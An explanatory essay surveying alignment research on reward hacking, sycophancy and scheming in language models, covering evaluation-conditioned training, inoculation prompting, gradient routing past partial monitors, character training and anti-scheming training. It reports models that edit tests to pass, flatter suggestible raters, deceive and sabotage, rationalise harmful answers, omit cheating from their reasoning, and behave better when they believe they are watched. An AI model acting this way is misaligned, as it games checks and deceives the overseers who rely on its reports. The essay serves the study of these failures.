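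This shows that a machine can pursue a goal it has to infer, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. But Minecraft is an easy test of the theory's weak point, because a player who places a block usually wants it there, whereas a rater who likes a neat patch may not want what the patch does. An assistant that learns from ratings would need a good model of that kind of error.

### Describing the evaluator

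Developers of language models don't have a formula for how each rater errs, but they can often describe a rater's weaknesses in words. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach such a description to every training example. When people use the model, the developers replace these descriptions with one of a better evaluator than any in the training data. In the payroll case, the description in training might be "skimmed the change and ran the program once", and the one that replaces it might be "recalculated every pay slip".

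In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training:

| Model's verdict | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | *s* |
| "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

With a suggestible evaluator (for example, *s* = 1.3), agreeing with a wrong sum earns 1.3 and correcting it earns only 1. When *s* is below 1, correcting the sum earns more. The model was given a label showing how suggestible its evaluator was. In the final test, the label showed a suggestibility of 0%, a value that never appeared in training.

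In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on political articles written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each article labeled by viewpoint. The final test used the label "UNBIASED", although the model had seen no unbiased articles in training. To check that any benefit came from the labels' meaning, the team also trained versions with the labels shuffled.

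| Measure | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement on sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |
| Even-handedness on politics | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |

Correct labels helped on both addition and politics, but the addition result averages two very different outcomes. In six of nine runs the model learned to use the labels, and in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as it began. On politics, the labels restored a little under half of the even-handedness lost to biased training. The model that never saw the biased data was the most even-handed, though it also refused to answer more often. A Claude model did the grading and a related one wrote the training articles, so Harris and colleagues take the political scores to show only the direction of the effect.

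Neither model probably learned to care about truth or balance. The addition task rewards a model for giving whatever answer its evaluator likes, so it encourages reward-seeking. When the team varied the label at test time, false agreement rose again as the label described a more suggestible evaluator. An agent in an assistance game would correct the sum for a suggestible evaluator too, because being suggestible doesn't change what the evaluator needs to know.

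The method is closer to Christiano's approval-directed agent, which chooses actions by considered approval. It could still be useful, because if a model can work out what an ideal evaluator would want, developers can ask for that without having to give ratings of that quality. But the good behaviour depends on the label, and a model that inferred its real evaluator was careless might act on that instead.

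### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting also changes what a model believes about its training. When developers suspect that a training task rewards bad behaviour, they add an instruction that allows or requests that behaviour, then remove the instruction afterwards. According to one such prompt, reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case".

Suppose a model learns to edit the tests on coding tasks while understanding that its developers would object. Training then reinforces whatever in the model made it willing to defy them, which may affect its behaviour elsewhere. If the developers have said that editing the tests is fine, the same edit is compatible with doing as they ask, so training has no defiance to reinforce.

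MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this remedy. They found that a model trained to cheat on coding tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage work, but that a one-line change to the prompt reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time in training. The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage* reports that strictly forbidding the cheating made sabotage and lying more likely. A model can therefore learn quite different things from the same rewarded behaviour, depending on what it has been told about that behaviour.

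Other groups have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Models trained without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned, while models trained with one scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, cheating in that replication produced misalignment only inconsistently, so there would have been less misalignment for inoculation to prevent.

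A good score on standard tests may also be misleading. *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) reports that after inoculation prompting or other common remedies, a model can behave well on ordinary questions but still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training. Inoculation prompting naturally carries this risk because it teaches a model to cheat in one context and relies on it to treat other contexts differently.

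Successful inoculation also does not show that a model has acquired the overseer's aims. If the prompt tells a model that its only goal is to pass the tests, an obedient model and a reward-seeker both pass them. Inoculation may stop cheating from corrupting a model's other motives, but it gives the model no practice in choosing the overseer's aims over a high score.

### Saying it and learning from it

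Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief a model already holds could replace an inoculation prompt. This would help when developers don't control all of a model's later training. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Then they gave it the same RL on faulty coding problems, without the prompt.

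The documents seemed to work, in that the model described reward hacking favourably, defended the view in debates, and approved more of the cheating answers it later learned from. Yet after RL it was more misaligned than a model that had not seen the documents. Averaged over ten measures of misalignment, the four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without scored 0.25 to 0.36.

One explanation is that the documents couldn't undo an association from the model's original training data, in which people mostly describe cheating as bad. The documents may even have strengthened it. Jose and Stastny tested this by writing documents that linked reward hacking to something unrelated, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents gave more answers based on consequences. This suggests that documents could create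 a new association that affected later learning, even though they failed to override an old one. The experiments used one model and one set of tasks, and a much larger set of documents might work better.

Teaching a model that ratings are only evidence of what raters want doesn't determine how training on those ratings changes it. The model could correctly explain that hurried raters overrate neat patches and still learn from their scores like any other model.

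### Confining what cheating teaches

Developers can also use their own doubts about a score to decide which parts of a model learn from it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT for cases where a monitor catches only some of the cheating. The usual response is to penalise whatever the monitor flags, but the cheating it misses still earns reward.

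In one of their toy tasks, for example, a small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a flaw in the scoring gave it extra reward for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" every time.

GRAFT leaves the reward alone and works as follows:

1. Developers add two sets of new parameters to the model, one to keep and one to throw away.
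2. The model attempts the tasks with both sets switched on.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt as cheating, only the disposable set learns from it. Otherwise both sets learn.
4. Alongside this, developers usually train the set they will keep on separate tasks where the model can't cheat.
5. At the end, they delete the disposable set.

Ward and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, which the monitor detected, or by removing the rule that it could use each number only once, which the monitor didn't detect. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing tests but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. Someone who relied on the monitor would have thought the model had stopped cheating. With GRAFT, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero once the researchers deleted the disposable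 set, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Inoculation prompting reduced the cheating without eliminating it, though it did as well as GRAFT in a version where only half the puzzles allowed cheating.

When the monitor misses an attempt to cheat, training still updates both sets of parameters. That did little harm in these experiments, presumably because the model had already found a detectable trick that earned full reward. It could do more harm if the monitor couldn't detect any of the cheats that earned reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary on Anthropic's research blog, that they tested only small models and simple monitors.

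In GRAFT, the developers, not the model, treat the score as doubtful evidence. The method may remove more than one narrow trick, since the disposable parameters sometimes caused other kinds of cheating in other tasks. But removing what a model learned by cheating doesn't determine what the rest of the model is trying to do. A model that solves puzzles honestly because honest answers score well would also pass this test.

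### Rewarding good character

OpenAI has tried to train the motives more directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary RL and compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of RL without it.

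The trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. The improvement carried over between subjects. Training on health conversations alone improved the model's scores on deception and reward hacking, and training without any health or science conversations still improved its medical answers. The model was also harder to prompt into harmful behaviour by asking it to play a bad character, but it was just as responsive to prompts asking for helpful medical answers.

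These results are much broader than a habit learned for one type of question would produce, but they are harder to interpret as evidence about aims because the grader rewarded the traits themselves. A model would improve across many tests whether it had come to care about honesty or had learned that graders generally like honesty. Resisting a harmful prompt is some evidence against the simplest kind of approval-seeking, in which a model gives whoever wrote the prompt what they ask for, but it doesn't rule out a model that expects a reward for resisting. Planting conflicting beliefs about the grader would be a better test, since the honesty of OpenAI's partly trained o3 model depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.

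Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to spoil the model by training it on bad medical advice. It held up much better than a comparison model, especially on tests unrelated to health. However, the comparison model had received no RL, so RL in general may explain some of the difference.

### Teaching character through documents

An idea that takes fewer resources is to have a model read about well-behaved AI systems before RL begins. People hope this will work partly because of earlier experiments. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) found that documents that merely discussed a model's tendency to cheat could make it cheat more or less often.

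OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the idea on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems faced a choice and behaved well, another on the same number in which they behaved badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training, but not safety training, which might have hidden the differences.

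On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the two that had read documents scored about the same on most tests, and at least as well as the copy that had read none. On one test, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of all three were too close to tell apart. Knowing which choice a good AI system makes in a story had little effect on the choices these models made in their own work. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model.

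Anthropic has reported better results from explaining to a model why it should behave well. Khursheed and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as finding that such explanations can help good behaviour carry over to new situations. They also report that the effects lasted through later RL that rewarded harmlessness. That is a fairly easy test, because the later rewards favoured the same behaviour.

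### When later rewards oppose the character

Khursheed and colleagues made the test much harder in a second experiment. They used the same small model, which they had trained to follow a set of rules and which still learned to cheat on coding tasks. They rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and for refusing the same requests in plain language.

Before this RL, the original model had no training in the rules and gave harmful answers to 8% of a separate set of disguised requests.

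| Model | Harmful answers after 60 steps of RL | Share of harmful answers at the end whose reasoning argued that the rules didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | 34% |
| Models trained on the rules | 60% | 92% |

By the end, after 120 steps, the models trained on the rules gave harmful answers about as often as the original. They still remembered the rules. In one case, a model reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon", so helping with it wouldn't break the rule against serious harm. Reminding the models of their rules at that point didn't restore the refusals.

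Two further comparisons suggest that the rules themselves had little influence. The rule against harm didn't cause the slower start, because a model trained without it was slowed about as much. It also made little difference whether the models had learned bare rules, rules to follow because the document said so, or rules with an underlying purpose. This second result seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results on explanations, but Khursheed and colleagues used an odd purpose, advancing American interests, and trained each version only once.

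Other experiments rewarded models for both following the rules and behaving badly. Even when some of the reward went to answers that followed the rules on other requests, the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests reached 65% by the end of training. Rewarding models for following the rules in conversation did not reduce cheating on coding tasks.

Some of the character remained. After the RL on harmful requests, the original model lied more, while the models trained on the rules lied hardly any more than before. A weak version of the claim that training can instil good aims therefore still holds, because some good behaviour lasted where the new rewards didn't cover it. But an aim-pursuer would treat a reward for helping someone make a weapon as a sign that the grading had gone wrong. These models kept their knowledge of the rules and learned to justify the behaviour that earned the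 reward. The experiment was deliberately artificial, with the disguise used in half of the training examples, and developers would hope to catch a reward that harmful.

The same may happen to training aimed specifically at cheating. Khursheed and colleagues describe work by Colognese and Ward (2026), who trained models to have a character opposed to cheating and then rewarded them for cheating. The models that still learned to cheat rationalised it more and left it out of their written reasoning more often.

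### Good behaviour and the belief that it is a test

The most direct evidence on whether better behaviour depends on a model's beliefs comes from an experiment that altered the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing some other agenda. The researchers gave o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles, such as taking no covert actions and reporting any violations, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They hoped this would teach the models to avoid scheming for the right reasons, instead of only when the models expected scrutiny.

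A covert action here means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Other researchers built the tests separately so that they would differ from the training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations like those of real users | 31.4% | 14.2% |

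Covert actions fell by about 97%, but deception in realistic conversations fell by only 55%. OpenAI measured the two differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it did not fully understand why deception fell less. It raised the possibility that the models could tell they were being tested. After the training, they wrote more often about being evaluated.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being evaluated made covert actions more common, and inserting such thoughts made them less common. Part of the good behaviour therefore depended on the models believing they were being tested. This belief is broader than a belief about what a grader rewards, since a model might be more careful under observation without thinking about a score. Good behaviour still shouldn't depend on it if the overseer wants the same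 conduct when nobody is watching.

The models' motives may have improved even as their awareness of tests increased. Ordinary RL also makes models more aware of tests, so the anti-scheming training may not have caused all of the increase. Khursheed and colleagues report that the benefits of the anti-scheming training declined only slightly when the models had more RL to improve their abilities, although that RL didn't reward scheming. OpenAI warned that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from the outside as one that has learned to hide it. Telling them apart would require tests that a model mistakes for ordinary work, and these become harder to build as models get better at recognizing tests.
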